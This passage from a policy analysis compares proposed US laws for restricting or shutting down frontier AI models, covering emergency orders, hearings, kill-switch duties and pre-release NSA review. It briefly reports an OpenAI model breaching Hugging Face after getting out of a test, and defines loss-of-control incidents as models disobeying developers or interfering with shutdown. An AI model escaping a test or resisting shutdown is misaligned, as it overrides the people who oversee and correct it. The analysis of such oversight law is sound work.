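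The definition would also have affected the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could find the same software flaws. The bill makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, unless it comes from a foundation model, a class that includes GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a rival's model is "publicly available". But the limit on the exception suggests that the drafters did not want developers to justify each dangerous model by pointing to earlier ones, the problem Wallace and colleagues identified when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models already released. Anthropic would have had a better argument about scale, since a few minor flaws fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

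The power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below this threshold, which is ten times the EU's. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so the power would not cover a smaller model that became dangerous through better training methods.

### Provisional orders, final orders and the hearing

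The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Normally the developer would get notice beforehand, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the Secretary thought the danger left no time for this, the Secretary could issue the order first, with a written explanation of the urgency. Each order would have to describe the source of the risk, the restrictions, any repair that would remove the risk, and the conditions for lifting the order. Lutnick's letters of 12 and 30 June gave Anthropic no such conditions.

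A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another against the same activity unless the facts were materially different. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, it would also have to apply them to the model and include the results. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

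The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing on the provisional order. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This puts the burden of proof on the government, as the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*. But the bill does not define adequate evidence, and the judge at the hearing would be the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose. The clause on sharing evidence also makes no exception for classified material. If the order rested on an intelligence report, officials would have to show it to the developer, find other grounds, or argue that secrecy laws override the clause.

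The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Under the bill, outside auditors licensed by the government would also audit the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could decide not to act.

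### One order, day by day

Suppose an auditor finds that a new hosted model can attack power grids with little human help. The Secretary decides there is no time to warn the developer and orders it to shut the model off. Day 0 is the day the developer receives the order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −3 | The auditor reaches its conclusion and has 72 hours to report it |
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once; the Secretary must promptly offer it a chance to fix the problem |
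| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 4 | The developer asks for a hearing, six days before the deadline |
| 34 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing; the Secretary upholds the order |
| 40 | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse, and must publish it |
| 41 | The developer sues in the federal trial court in Washington |
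| 51 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 130 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The developer could also apply to have the order lifted, for example after repairing the model, and would get an answer within 14 days. If it ignored the order, it would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting through a 45-day provisional order could cost $450 million. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

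Until day 40, the developer could go to court only to claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's position under it, was unconstitutional. A claim that the Secretary was using a valid law to punish the company for its opinions would probably have to wait until then. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction on that kind of claim against the Defense Department in California, 17 days after it sued.

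If the Secretary never issued a final order, the courts could review the provisional one only on such constitutional claims. Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, so under this bill he could have lifted it before the hearing decision was due, without having to defend its legality in court.

Once an order was final, the court could set it aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. US export law denied Anthropic's customers this kind of review in June. But the burden would then be on the developer, and the judge could not suspend the order just because the developer seemed likely to win. The bill requires courts to move as fast as they can. At the pace of Anthropic's two supply-chain cases, the final judgment would come on day 212 or day 241, after one or two renewals.

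The bill does not specify whether a customer such as Legion LegalTech could sue over a final order. Only the developer would have the right to a hearing and the right to seek the order's removal, and the department would not have to publish provisional orders. Customers might therefore lose access to a model for weeks without an official explanation.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

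An emergency order could stop a developer from publishing weights, because the bill counts making a model available for copying as deployment. After publication, the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A person who had independently downloaded the weights would not be acting with the developer, and section 8 would not require them to delete their copy.

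Under a clause on altered models, an order would also cover versions that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and new models trained largely on the original's outputs, unless the order states otherwise. This would stop the developer from relaunching a banned model under another name. But the clause doesn't change who must obey the order, so someone with no connection to the developer who fine-tuned a downloaded copy would still be free to share it.

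Cloud companies are a harder case. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to have a contract with Moonshot, and a host running a model under such a contract might well be acting in concert with the developer. A host relying on an MIT licence, which needs no further dealings with the developer, would have a good argument that it was acting alone. The government might then be able to stop large hosts from running one open-weight model but not another, purely because the licences differ.

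### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Action taken any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. This is the bill's main protection against another order like the one in June.

The protection depends on the reason for the restriction. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, while David Sacks publicly justified the order by describing a cyberweapon. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the government would have emphasised the foreign intelligence risk so that it could keep using export law, and Anthropic would have emphasised the cyberweapon justification. A judge would have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the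 real reason, perhaps by examining phone calls and internal messages.

The clause also covers informal action that has the purpose or effect of limiting a model. OpenAI might have used it to challenge the White House's request about GPT-5.6, but it would have had to sue the officials whose approval it wanted.

The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this was aimed at state safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan proposed a revision that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The article describes no change to the emergency orders, and Trahan had not published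 a revised bill by 26 November.

The FRONTIER Act has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill would require large providers of hosted models to maintain the ability to shut those models down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people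 or causes $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and loss of control.

Under the bill, an incident could count as loss of control without causing deaths or damage, for example if a model disobeyed its developer in a high-stakes setting. The Secretary would therefore have more discretion than the bill's casualty figures suggest. The loss-of-control category would fit the June dispute poorly, because officials feared what people might do with Fable 5 rather than what the model might do on its own. It also would not clearly cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the breach began in a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the model got out.

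The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would fail. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The developer would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. That could put a case before judges weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. The bill sets no burden of proof and no expiry date for an order, although the measures would have to be proportionate to the incident.

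If a model were shut down, its provider would have to notify users where practicable, and preserve the weights and usage records so that investigators could study the model and the provider could restore it. Violating these duties or the order itself could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Like SB 1047's final text, it requires an off switch only where someone can operate one. It would not cover a company that published weights without hosting the model, though it could cover a cloud company that earned enough from the same model. Officials would have to update these definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, but a new definition would not let anyone switch off private copies.

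The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January.

### The American AI Security Act and the Senate draft

The American AI Security Act would have the government examine AI models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful new models and to substantially modified ones, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological abilities, and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if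 the government missed the deadline.

That last rule makes the government bear the consequences of its own delay. An agency that did nothing would lose its power to stop the release, unlike Maryland's film censors. However, if the developer was about to publish weights, missing the deadline by a day could make that loss permanent. To avoid this, the NSA might recommend changes it had not properly justified.

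In late November the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power officials should have and who would run the tests, and they had not published a text. There has been no public sign of an agreed bill since.

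| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Planned release or substantial modification | Government judges a model unsafe |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then a written factual finding | Determination after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | NSA tests and the developer's information | Under negotiation |
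| Deadline | Hearing decision within 30 days of the request | Five days to answer the developer; silence means no | 30 days, with one 30-day extension | Not published |
| Burden of proof | Secretary at the hearing; developer in court | Not stated | Not reported | Not published |
| Reviewer | Commerce, then the trial court in Washington | Homeland Security, then the appeals court in Washington | NSA; no appeal reported | Federal court |
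| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None stated | Developer may release if the government misses the deadline | Not published |
| Reach over downloaded copies | None over independent holders | None over private copies; large hosts covered | Acts before release; no recall reported | Not published |

### Which provisions answer which worry

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary use of that power. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that he responded to President Trump's executive order of 2 June by proposing mandatory third-party testing. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what he wants because it provides for outside auditors, written reasons, shared evidence and expiry dates. Its auditors would examine a company's safety practices and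 report dangers, but the Secretary would still decide whether to stop a model.

In September Amodei went further and urged the whole industry to slow down, hoping to gain a year or two for safety research. His plan, according to an Associated Press account in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, includes giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, which OpenAI's Sam Altman also committed to do. The FRONTIER Act would support such scrutiny at the largest companies, but its emergency orders each address one developer and a specific danger, and were not designed to slow the whole industry.

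Gottheimer is concerned that nobody outside the company has to approve a model before its public release. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he argues that the government should test new models and either approve them or require changes. He told a Washington audience in November that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, had proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their bill would make compliance a condition of release.

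Mandatory review matters most for open-weight models, because the government cannot recall them after release. For hosted models, a review could still prevent harm in the first hours or days after release.

The NSA's 60-day limit would ease some worries about delay, but 60 days could still equal between a quarter and a half of a new model's lead over open-weight rivals in hacking ability. The 60-day period might also apply repeatedly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If regulators treated each version as a substantial modification, a review of one could still be under way when the next was ready. Much would depend on how Commerce defined "substantial modification".

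In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic, which supports the fear of political abuse. The FRONTIER Act would make such retaliation harder to hide because it sets an exclusive route, requires written findings and limits renewals. Its weakest point is the first 45 days, when the official who imposed the order also decides the appeal and the courts can do very little. Sponsors could fix this by letting the developer ask a judge for interim relief as soon as it receives a provisional order. The government would then have to defend some orders before it had finished its tests, but a judge could leave an order in place while testing continued.

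A bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than temporary orders. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal safety agency.

Like the China FIREWALL Act, these bills will lapse unless they pass by 3 January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities in the next Congress at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A new law would therefore need either President Trump's consent or substantial Republican support.
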